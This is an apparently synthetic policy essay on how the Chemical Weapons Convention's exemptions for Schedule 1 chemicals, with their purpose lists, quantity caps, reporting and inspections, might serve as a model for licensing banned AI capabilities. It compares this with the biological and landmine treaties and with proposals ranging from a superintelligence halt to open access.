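# Chemical Weapons Convention exemptions as a model for licensing prohibited AI capabilities

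## What the Chemical Weapons Convention bans and what it allows

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the international treaty that bans chemical weapons. It took effect in 1997 and had 193 member countries, called States Parties, at the end of 2024. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs it. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement on what AI systems must never do, the OPCW has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all.

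The treaty also lets states make and keep small amounts of the poisons it bans. A laboratory needs some nerve agent to test whether a gas mask stops it, and much the same is true of detectors and antidotes. The negotiators therefore had to write the ban and the exemption together. People who want to ban certain AI capabilities face a similar drafting problem, because those who defend against a dangerous capability often need access to it.

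### A ban that rests on a definition

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, in the consolidated text with changes up to 2020, has 24 articles and three annexes, and the ban fits on one page. Under Article I, each State Party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, make military preparations to use them, or help or encourage anyone else to do these things. It also undertakes to destroy its chemical weapons and production plants, and not to use riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare.

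The ban in Article I has no exception for research or defence, but Article II allows both through its definition of a chemical weapon. The definition includes munitions that release toxic chemicals and equipment specifically for use with them. Its widest part covers toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them), unless the holder intends them for a purpose that the Convention does not prohibit and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is called the general purpose criterion. Because it is part of the definition, a small amount of nerve agent that a state keeps for testing masks is not a chemical weapon, so the state needs no exception to the ban.

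The holder has to satisfy both halves of the criterion, the purpose and the amount. The limit on amount matters a lot in practice because stocks are easier to observe than intentions. A government that holds several hundred tonnes of nerve agent and claims to be testing masks has chemical weapons by this definition, and nobody needs to prove its intentions.

"Toxic chemical" is also defined broadly, as any chemical that can kill, temporarily disable or permanently injure people or animals through its chemical effect on the body, whatever its origin or method of production. The definition isn't limited to a fixed list, so a newly invented poison is banned if someone produces it for an attack.

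A diagnostic laboratory may lawfully hold a few milligrams of saxitoxin, the nerve poison that causes paralytic shellfish poisoning, for its tests. Since 1999, international transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes have been exempt from the usual 30 days' advance notice. The same vial becomes a chemical weapon if its owner intends to poison someone with it.

### The three schedules

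A rule about purposes gives inspectors little to count, so the Convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The schedules identify the chemicals that states must report and inspectors must check. They are not a list of banned substances, and a chemical on no schedule can still be a chemical weapon.

Schedule 1 is the strictest. The guidelines for filling it appear in NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals* (the NACWC is India's national office for the Convention). They direct the States Parties to consider whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a chemical weapon. They also bring in chemicals without such a history that pose a high risk for at least one of these reasons:

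- The chemical is a close structural relative of something already on Schedule 1 and probably has comparable properties.
- It is lethal or incapacitating enough, and has the other properties, to serve as a weapon.
- It can act as the precursor in the last single step of making a Schedule 1 chemical.

The remaining criterion for Schedule 1 is that the chemical has little or no use for purposes the Convention permits, so an extremely deadly substance can stay off the list because many people need it. The nerve agents sarin and VX are on Schedule 1. Phosgene would seem to meet the criterion about past use, since armies used it in the First World War, but plastics makers consume it in bulk, and it is on Schedule 3. That schedule covers chemicals that have been or could be used as weapons and that industry may produce in large commercial quantities. Schedule 2 lies between the two and covers chemicals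 that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make on that scale. The guidelines are considerations to weigh and set no fixed threshold, so there is room for argument about borderline chemicals.

### Permitted purposes, and the shorter list for Schedule 1

Article II(9) lists the purposes that the Convention does not prohibit. These are broad and include some military purposes. For example, an air force may handle a toxic rocket propellant because it uses the propellant for thrust, not for its toxicity. Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, has a much shorter list for Schedule 1 chemicals.

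| Purpose | Toxic chemicals in general, Article II(9) | Schedule 1 chemicals, Part VI |
|---|---|---|
| Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Yes | Yes |
| Protective (defence against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons) | Yes | Yes |
| Industrial, agricultural, other peaceful purposes | Yes | No |
| Military purposes unconnected with chemical weapons and not dependent on toxicity as a method of warfare | Yes | No |
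| Law enforcement, including domestic riot control | Yes | No |

Part VI also reverses the default for Schedule 1 chemicals. A state may hold most toxic chemicals as long as the quantity is consistent with a permitted purpose, but it may not produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use a Schedule 1 chemical unless it meets every one of a set of conditions. The purpose must be on the short list. The types and amounts must be "strictly limited to those which can be justified" for that purpose, which is a harder standard than consistency and puts the burden on the holder. States must also stay within caps of one tonne, keep most production at a single small-scale facility in each country, and accept inspections by the OPCW.

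The short list of permitted uses for Schedule 1 chemicals is tolerable partly because the guidelines keep most substances with a large civil market off the schedule, so excluding industry and agriculture does little harm. It is much less clear whether anyone could draw up a comparable list of AI capabilities that are dangerous and nearly useless for ordinary work. For instance, both attackers and the people who repair software need to find its flaws.

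### The OPCW and the National Authorities

The OPCW has three organs. All States Parties sit in the Conference, which normally meets every year. Each has one vote, and the Conference decides matters of substance by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. It elects an Executive Council of 41 members for two-year terms. Council seats are divided by region, and some in each region usually go to the countries with the most significant chemical industries. The Council handles doubts about compliance and can take grave cases to the UN Security Council. The Technical Secretariat is the staff, including the inspectors. To protect the secrets of states and companies, it must work in the least intrusive way that is still effective and may request only the information it needs.

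The Convention places duties on governments and none directly on laboratories or companies. Article VII requires each State Party to make the treaty's prohibitions part of its own criminal law, for everyone on its territory and for its nationals abroad, and to set up a National Authority to deal with the OPCW. In practice, a chemical firm reports to its National Authority, which reports to the OPCW. The quality of each country's laws therefore limits how well the system works.

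### AI capabilities and red lines

An AI capability is something a model can do when someone asks and nothing prevents it, such as writing a working attack on a computer network. A model has the capability even if no one ever uses it. Capabilities come from training, which produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies.

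Compute is the processing used to train or run a model, measured in operations (FLOP) or in chips and hours. Legislators like it because they can set a numerical threshold for it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's Senate Bill 53 starts its definition of a frontier model at 10²⁶. These thresholds place extra duties on developers but ban nothing. They are based on the size of the training effort, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

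A red line is an AI capability, behaviour or use that is to be banned entirely. Schwab and colleagues sort prohibitions by whether they target what a system can do, what someone does with it, or the harm that results. A capability ban requires testing models before release, a use ban requires policing conduct, and an outcome ban relies on incident reports and liability after the damage. The Schedule 1 rules are the Convention's closest equivalent to a capability ban, because they apply to possession before anyone has misused anything.

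The analogy with toxicity still needs some care. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, because the harm also depends on who is using the model and how well the target can defend itself. This is close to the thinking behind the general purpose criterion. The paper also traces the idea of AI red lines partly to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which it interprets as prohibiting some risks because they are too grave to manage. That is half right for chemical weapons, since the Convention prohibits the weapons but manages toxic chemicals that have permitted uses.

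### Proposed bans and existing treaties

The Global Call for AI Red Lines began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with a demand for an international agreement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, among them Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW. It defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Its organisers report that the same six domains came up at each of their workshops:

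- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- loss of human control over AI systems
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

At the Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London in December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries drew up a list of seven items in a closed session. It covers the same ground as the campaign's list, with manipulation and children's safety combined into one item, and adds autonomous control of critical infrastructure and a domain for human rights and justice. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which records the session, reports that the specific red lines had notable support among participants but not full consensus. The overlap between the two lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because The Future Society organised the roundtable and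 helps run the campaign.

Several proposed AI red lines that are supposed to hold under any circumstances already allow exceptions, but they don't specify who can grant permission or for what. One of the campaign's examples would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, which seems to allow controlled release. Another would prohibit systems that replicate themselves without explicit human authorisation. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, likewise forbids AI systems to copy or improve themselves without human approval and assistance. Its line on weapons of mass destruction has no such exception. It says that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design them, and read literally, that would apply even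 to a defence laboratory working on antidotes.

Apparently no treaty in force bans an AI capability. The campaign's organisers would have good reason to cite one, but the precedents they list are of other kinds: a UNESCO recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, an understanding between the American and Chinese heads of state that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, voluntary pledges by companies, and the EU's AI Act, which bans certain applications within the EU. They do cite one treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It obliges its parties to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the organisers describe it as essentially technology-neutral, so it doesn't restrict what a model may be able to do.

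National law offers negotiators little to copy. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions and found 127 prohibitions on general-purpose AI, of which 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Only about a fifth of the capability prohibitions are binding, and none of the 127 sets a capability threshold. One concerns CBRN weapons and none concerns offensive cyber capability. The survey leaves out defence, as well as the United States and China, where developers build most of the strongest models, so it may have missed some rules.

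Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026 has not changed the situation. In September, 22 leaders called for oversight of frontier models and for states to explore a new institution under the UN. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and sets no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. In November, talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons ended with a promise to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Those talks run by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. At a summit in Barbados two days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls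 for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That target is already about a year past the campaign's deadline.

Several participants at the Athens Roundtable preferred to skip new treaties and have courts extend the existing weapons conventions to AI. This has some merit for chemical weapons, since Article I already forbids a state to assist a chemical weapons programme "in any way", and handing over an AI tool could well count as assistance. But it would not address cyberattacks or loss of control, and a judgment against assistance would not settle which model a defence laboratory may use, or how much. In a March 2026 report, the OPCW began to list the ways AI could aid chemical weapons.

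If states ban an AI capability, people who build defences against it or test new models for it will still have reasons to want it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets such people use small quantities of nerve agents for a few permitted purposes, and their governments must account for most of this to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Could states keep a banned AI capability available in the same way, in small, licensed and declared amounts?

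## Choosing between a total ban, a ban with exemptions and open access

States considering a ban on an AI capability have to decide early whether to let anyone keep it. They could stop the technology almost completely, ban it but license a few users, or leave it widely available and put their effort into defences. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the treaties on biological weapons and landmines each ban a kind of weapon but allow defensive work. They do so in quite different words, and their records show how much the wording matters.

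### How three treaties word their exceptions

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine maker may therefore grow anthrax bacteria. The general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention follows the same idea, but the biological treaty, unlike the chemical treaty, has no numerical caps, list of germs, duty to report or inspectors. Its parties agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year about their high-security laboratories, and in 1991 to include information about their defence programmes, but many have often sent nothing.

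The Mine Ban Convention, in force since 1999, bans anti-personnel mines. People who clear minefields need mines to practise on and to test detectors, so Article 3 lets states keep some for developing and teaching ways to find, clear and destroy them. States may keep only "the minimum number absolutely necessary" and must report every year how many they have kept.

| Treaty | Exempt uses | Limit on amount | Reports | Inspectors |
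|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Prophylactic, protective and other peaceful purposes | Whatever the purpose justifies | None in the treaty | None |
| Mine Ban Convention | Development and training in mine detection, clearance and destruction | The minimum necessary, with no figure | Yearly | None standing; the parties can vote to send a fact-finding mission |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 1 | Research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes | Whatever the purpose justifies, up to one tonne | Yearly, and before transfers | Routine |

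The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then broke it on a huge scale. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites to work on turning anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus into weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Other countries had no right to send inspectors. They could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Defectors exposed the programme, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a comparison of five security agreements. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

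Better wording in Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention would probably not have stopped Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, because tonnes of weaponised anthrax were clearly not vaccine research. The problem was that the treaty did not require the Soviet government to make declarations or accept inspections. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed method out of concern for proprietary information.

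In 2001 journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, in a project called Clear Vision, to learn how well it would spread an agent. American officials regarded this as defensive work. Some arms control experts thought it broke the Biological Weapons Convention, because Article I bans devices designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes and makes no exception for studying them. The treaty's parties had no agreed way to settle the question.

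The dispute over the landmine exemption is about how many mines countries may keep for training. Several delegations that negotiated the Mine Ban Convention understood the permitted minimum to mean hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands. In the early 2010s Turkey and Finland each kept roughly 15,000 or more, while many other parties kept none. Campaigners have complained for years about governments that report the same stock every year and show no sign of using it in training. But the treaty sets no cap, so the complaints rarely do more than embarrass these governments. The damage is limited, since the parties have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines and kept only a tiny fraction for training. Outsiders can challenge these stocks only because governments report them every year.

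Quantity limits and inspections don't guarantee compliance. Syria used chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the OPCW could investigate, and the other parties suspended some of Syria's rights. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for neither response when the Soviet Union violated it.

### A near-total halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, have long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. MIRI's detailed proposal is a draft treaty from November 2025, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines artificial superintelligence as any AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

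They first argue that nobody knows how to give such a system human values. They note that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, a risk no government would accept from a nuclear plant. They also think a halt has to come before anyone builds the dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control everything people do with it, which is much harder than controlling training. Nobody can say how much more progress would produce superintelligence, so the draft bans any activity that materially advances toward it. The United States and China would lead the coalition and govern the agreement through a council.

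AI systems improve through larger training runs and better algorithms. The draft addresses the size of training runs through compute thresholds and monitored chip sites, and addresses research separately in Article VIII. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the processing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a developer could match an earlier model after five years with less than half a percent of the processing, so a limit on size alone would soon do little to restrict capabilities.

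Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to build
- ways to spread training over scattered computers, or otherwise escape the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient chips

An international office would classify research as "controlled" or "prohibited". Governments would monitor controlled research and let the office review it. They would stop prohibited research completely, and would not fund, host, teach or publish it. The office could move the boundary between the two categories as the technology changed.

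The draft still allows many activities. Article VIII encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots built for one task. People could go on using existing chatbots, on chips that inspectors monitor, and anyone could train a small model without permission. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft has a ban, a monitored middle category and a list of unrestricted uses. But the Convention lets laboratories keep small amounts of nerve agent to study defences against it, and the draft has no such exemption for superintelligence.

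The treaty's least settled part is the line between a specific application and general capability. It lists scientific discovery as an exempt application, but a model that is good at science in general would be close to what the treaty is meant to prevent. The office would have to decide such cases one by one. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a stricter version of Article VIII, which has no explicit exemption for applications and restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. A hospital team that improved a widely used training method to work better on its own scans could be restricted by this version.

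Scher and colleagues accept that their plan has serious drawbacks. They call research restrictions "normally a bad idea", and they admit that governments could abuse the monitoring and that the world would lose useful AI. They think the present course is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They argue against relying on defences instead, because at least one new technology will almost certainly favour the attacker too strongly. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have a period in which to strike first.

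The restrictions would last until alignment researchers had a record of success over many years, which could take decades. The authors concede that the political will for this does not exist yet. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders presented in September 2026 would go further by banning superintelligence permanently, and would also create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

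### A ban with licensed exceptions

Other people worry about particular dangerous capabilities but think somebody has to use them. Cyberattacks are the clearest example, since attackers and defenders look for the same flaws in software. If a developer releases a flaw-finding model to everyone at once, both groups start work on the same day, and an attacker needs only one flaw. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, an essay prompted by an Anthropic model, argues that defenders need a better model than attackers have, and need it first, because otherwise attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. Criminals used to be short of talent, since most skilled people don't want to be criminals. The essay warns that AI could remove this shortage and let attackers expand as far as their money allows.

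Testing is another reason for a licence. To find out whether a new model could help someone make a nerve agent, a specialist has to try to get that help from it. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, reports that Anthropic advertised for a chemical weapons expert to design such tests, and OpenAI reportedly sought someone similar. He compares the role to that of a treaty inspector, except that these experts answer only to their employers. The OPCW knows a great deal about chemical weapons but cannot require an AI company to show it test results. Sofi wants companies to submit their weapons-related tests to an outside body. An exemption could let companies continue this otherwise prohibited safety testing on condition that they report the results.

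A government with a defence laboratory will also find it easier to sign a ban that lets the laboratory stay open. Without an exemption, it may refuse to sign, hide the work or stretch the definitions. The dispute over the CIA's bomblet is a mild example of stretched definitions, because under a rule for defensive replicas the agency would have known what it could build and whom to inform.

Licensing also has risks. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies. Governments might also focus money and attention on keeping models away from criminals while old computer systems stay unpatched. Concentration of power is less of a risk under the Chemical Weapons Convention because a small stock of sarin is rarely profitable. But a licence to use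 the best cyber model could be very valuable, so companies would lobby for one and licence holders would want to keep rivals out.

### Wide access and stronger defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue for wide access in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change the world gradually and through ordinary institutions, as electricity and the internet did. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that try to restrict powerful AI to a few actors, such as licences to build or distribute strong models and bans on open-weight models.

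Narayanan and Kapoor object that developers who try to prevent misuse inside the model will block a lot of honest work or miss determined attackers. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or stealing passwords, and the request looks the same either way. It becomes part of an attack only when the person combines it with other steps, which happen outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives. For phishing, these are email filters, safer browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they are checks on people who order dangerous materials.

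They also doubt that a ban would hold. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, training gets cheaper every year, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. A policy that relies on keeping models scarce fails all at once if somebody leaks the weights, and by then society may have neglected its other defences. On moral grounds, they argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject, and they count the belief that superintelligence is imminent among these.

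*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, compares controls on AI with controls on nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls were enormously expensive but more or less enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. The paper argues that AI has no such physical bottleneck, and it estimates that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government serious about keeping strong AI scarce would therefore, on this view, have to control open-weight models and even paid access to strong ones. The paper also notes that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software, and that encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping after courts and presidents lifted the restrictions.

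Their position leaves more room for restricted access than their paper's title suggests. They agree that testing before release could give defenders useful time, and that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They would treat any time gained as temporary and use it for repairs to hospitals, schools and power grids. They disagree with supporters of licensing mainly over how long a restriction can last. If a capability reaches open-weight models within months, an exemption from the ban on it won't matter for much longer than that, so drafters should consider how long a restriction could last before writing any licence conditions.

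The evidence on cyberattacks has moved somewhat against the AI-as-normal-technology view. In 2025 its proponents wrote that automated tools for finding flaws tended to favour defenders. In September 2026, in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and said it was plausible that AI agents would upset the balance between attack and defence. Their argument that a ban would be unenforceable still holds, because it doesn't depend on that balance. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* supports them from outside the field, arguing that new risks usually resemble old ones and need less sweeping remedies than either alarmists or their critics suppose.

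### Arguments for and against the chemical analogy

Writers who recommend the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for AI mostly have its industrial controls in mind. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it one of the strongest examples of a global regime and points out that weapons makers and ordinary factories use many of the same precursors and equipment. The paper describes chemical weapons as a class with no legitimate use, but overlooks that the Convention lets states keep nerve agents for protection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws on earlier work that likens controlling precursors to controlling chips and treats OPCW inspections as a precedent for checking hardware. This comparison is sensible, but much less of the AI literature deals with the exemption for Schedule 1 chemicals, which concerns the finished poison rather than its ingredients.

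The main argument against the analogy is that governments have more reason to keep AI than they had to keep chemical weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and concludes that states gave up chemical weapons partly because these were unreliable and not very useful in war. AI is valuable to both armies and businesses, so every government has a strong reason to cheat on a ban or stay out of it. This argument seems right for AI as a whole, but it is weaker against a ban on one narrow capability, such as help with making nerve agents, which few governments would miss.

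Verification is also difficult. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars who recognise how hard it is to check software tend to propose limits on specific, well-defined capabilities, chosen partly for whether the limits could be verified. The chemical model fits that approach fairly well, because Schedule 1 is short and names its contents. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) prefers nuclear arms control as its guide, because the stakes are comparable and AI researchers already know the ideas behind deterrence. It grants that chemical treaties are useful on particular points and leaves them aside mainly to keep a short paper clear, so its preference is only weak evidence against them.

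### Three tests for an exemption

The treaties and the arguments about AI suggest three questions to ask before drafting an exemption. They are worth asking separately for each red line, because someone could reasonably want a complete halt on superintelligence and a licence system for cyber tools.

One test for an exemption is whether someone has a legitimate need that nothing else can meet. Armies do much of their chemical training with harmless substitutes, but the final tests of masks and detectors need the real agent. The need for live landmines is less clear, since many parties to the Mine Ban Convention keep none. Cyber tools should be compared with what defenders already have. Narayanan and Kapoor point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until it breaks. Fuzzers have been better than human experts at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download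 them. A licence applicant should therefore show that the banned model finds serious flaws that fuzzers and permitted models miss.

**Is a small amount tolerable?** The harm from landmines and nerve agents grows roughly with the quantity, so a cap limits what a thief or a dishonest government could do. Germs multiply, so someone who steals one vial can grow as much as they like, which is a good reason to doubt that a cap in grams would have rescued the biological treaty. Model weights are closer to germs than to sarin because a thief can easily copy them. For AI, a small amount would probably have to mean limited use of a model kept only on its owner's computers. No amount of superintelligence, as MIRI's researchers define it, would be tolerable, since they believe that a single one, built anywhere, could kill everyone.

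A ban with exemptions is easier to enforce if an outsider can tell permitted work from forbidden work. A laboratory that tests gas masks may use the same nerve agent that fills a shell, so the Chemical Weapons Convention relies on things inspectors can check, such as the site, the amount and the declared use. The Biological Weapons Convention relies on purpose alone, which is why the argument over the CIA's bomblet was never clearly settled. A persuasive email would also be hard to judge, because nothing in it shows whether a fraudster or a salesman wrote it. Searching software for flaws is a more promising candidate for an exemption. Attackers and defenders may search in the same way, but an inspector can ask whether the software's owner agreed to it.

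If a capability fails on need or on amount, a ban without exceptions is the better choice, provided that states can enforce it. The choice is harder when defenders badly need a capability but inspectors could not recognise its misuse. Licensing it would help violators hide what they were doing, while a total ban would deprive defenders of a tool they need. In that case the money is probably better spent on the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

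## Writing the list of permitted purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention permits Schedule 1 chemicals for four purposes: research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective. The same work can fit more than one of these purposes, and a dishonest government can describe weapons work in the same terms. An AI ban with exemptions would need its own list, and purposes are harder to tell apart in AI than in chemistry.

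### What the four purposes cover

The clearest medical use of a Schedule 1 chemical is a cancer drug. During the Second World War, American researchers studying nitrogen mustards as weapons found that they destroy white blood cells. In 1942 doctors at Yale gave one to a patient with lymphoma, a cancer of those cells, and modern chemotherapy grew out of the experiment. Companies still sell a nitrogen mustard called chlormethine as a gel for a rare lymphoma of the skin. A 60-gram tube contains about 10 milligrams of it. The Convention lists the same substance as HN2, two entries below mustard gas.

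Saxitoxin is mostly useful for food safety. Shellfish take up the toxin from algae, so laboratories test catches for it, and each laboratory keeps a little pure toxin of known strength to calibrate its instruments. This use doesn't fit the four purposes well, since testing mussels is not medicine and usually isn't research. It could count as protective, because Article II defines protective purposes to include those "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals". But when the States Parties relaxed the notice rule for small shipments of saxitoxin, they referred to medical and diagnostic purposes. A strict reader could still argue that the list leaves out shellfish testing, even though nobody objects to it.

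Protective work often needs the real agents. An antidote that works well against one nerve agent can fail against another, so researchers have to test it against each. Decontaminants need the same testing, and Chromatography Online describes a study that tracked how several of them break down A-234, a Novichok nerve agent. Doctors who suspect poisoning need a blood test. UNDEF's *Método de verificación de la exposición a los agentes nerviosos de Novichok*, from Argentina's defence university, summarises work in which researchers exposed human plasma to three Novichok agents to see whether such a test could detect them. Emergency crews also practise with live agent, and the OPCW (2025) reported running such courses in 2024.

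Few organisations need Schedule 1 chemicals. In Britain, 11 held licences in 2025 to use them for pharmaceutical, medical or research purposes, and only two of those could make them, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The country's single small-scale facility is at Porton Down, a government defence laboratory.

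### The double condition

Paragraph 2 of Part VI requires a state to have a listed purpose for its chemicals and to limit their types and quantities to what that purpose justifies.

A company that held 50 kilograms of chlormethine for its skin gel would have a permitted purpose and the right chemical, but too much of it. That amount would fill about five million tubes, far more than patients with a rare cancer could use. A clinic that kept sarin to treat patients would have the wrong type of chemical, since no treatment uses sarin. A police force that kept mustard gas for crowd control would not have a permitted purpose, even if it held only a few grams.

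Part VI is also stricter than Article II about purpose. Article II exempts a toxic chemical from the definition of a weapon if its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, but Part VI requires the holder to apply it to one. A state that kept a stock of nerve agent in a vault for years, without using any of it in tests or experiments, would find it hard to show that it had met this requirement.

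Inspectors explicitly check purpose at the smaller declared sites but not at the single small-scale facility, where production can be larger. At that facility, according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, they aim to verify that the state has declared its production correctly and keeps its total within one tonne. At the other declared sites, which may make no more than 10 kilograms a year each, they must also verify that quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose" and that nobody has diverted the chemical.

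The purpose a laboratory claims also determines how much it has to report. A laboratory may synthesise less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without declaring the work or being inspected, but this exemption doesn't cover protective work. A chemist who makes a milligram of nerve agent to calibrate a detector could plausibly call the work either research or protection, and has a good reason to choose research. Drafters of an AI rule should expect the same behaviour wherever one purpose requires less paperwork than another.

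### The right to protection and the duty to report it

Article X guarantees every State Party the right to research, "develop, produce, acquire, transfer or use means of protection" against a chemical attack for purposes the Convention permits. Its examples of protection include detectors, protective equipment, decontaminants and antidotes, but not toxic agents, so a state cannot use Article X to get around the limits in Part VI. A state can build any number of gas masks, but the nerve agent it uses to test them still counts towards its one-tonne limit.

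In return, each State Party "shall provide annually to the Technical Secretariat information on its programme". This is meant to reassure other countries, which might otherwise mistake a secret defence programme for a weapons programme.

Most states ignore this duty in any given year. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) lists 69 states that reported in 2025, a little over a third of the membership, and 17 of these reported having no protective programme. Japan, South Korea, Iran and the Netherlands, which hosts the OPCW, are not on the list. Since 1997, 165 of the 193 States Parties have reported at least once, so many governments evidently know how to file the report but don't do it regularly. The Secretariat sends reminders, but a state that doesn't report rarely faces any consequences.

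### Making agents in order to detect them

To identify an unknown chemical, an analyst often uses a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into charged fragments and sorts them by mass. The analyst then compares the pattern with those of known substances. If nobody has recorded the pattern for a particular nerve agent, the analyst may not be able to confirm that a sample contains it. Somebody therefore has to make a little of the agent, or a closely related compound, and record its pattern.

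In one such study, *Fragmentation pathways and structural characterization of organophosphorus compounds* (2016), a team of Iranian chemists recorded the fragmentation patterns of a series of Novichok-type compounds for the first time and gave verification of the Convention as their purpose. They argued that inspectors trying to identify such chemicals in the environment need reference patterns, people who can interpret them and a way to make suspected chemicals quickly on a tiny scale. Two members of the team's wider circle also worked on *Mass spectral study of the CWC related S alkyl methylphosphonochloridothioites*, in which Sarabadani, Naseri and colleagues made 32 other compounds to add to the OPCW's reference database. That database held mass spectra for 4,711 chemicals at the end of 2024.

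Later accounts called the 2016 compounds Novichok agents, which probably overstates what the team made. Their chemical names suggest they were relatives of the agents that the States Parties added to Schedule 1 in 2020, not those agents themselves. None of the compounds was on Schedule 1 in 2016, so Part VI did not apply. They fell under a broad Schedule 2 entry for chemicals with one small carbon group attached to phosphorus, but Schedule 2 has no short list of purposes. The general purpose criterion therefore applied, and making tiny amounts for a published detection study easily meets it.

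Even so, some people were uneasy about the work. Iraq attacked Iranian soldiers and civilians with chemical weapons in the 1980s, so Iran has an unusually strong reason to study detection. The United States has also accused Iran of developing drugs as weapons. The published paper is consistent with either purpose, because a chemist who makes a compound to record its pattern also learns something about how to make it for other reasons. Publication at least lets other countries see the work.

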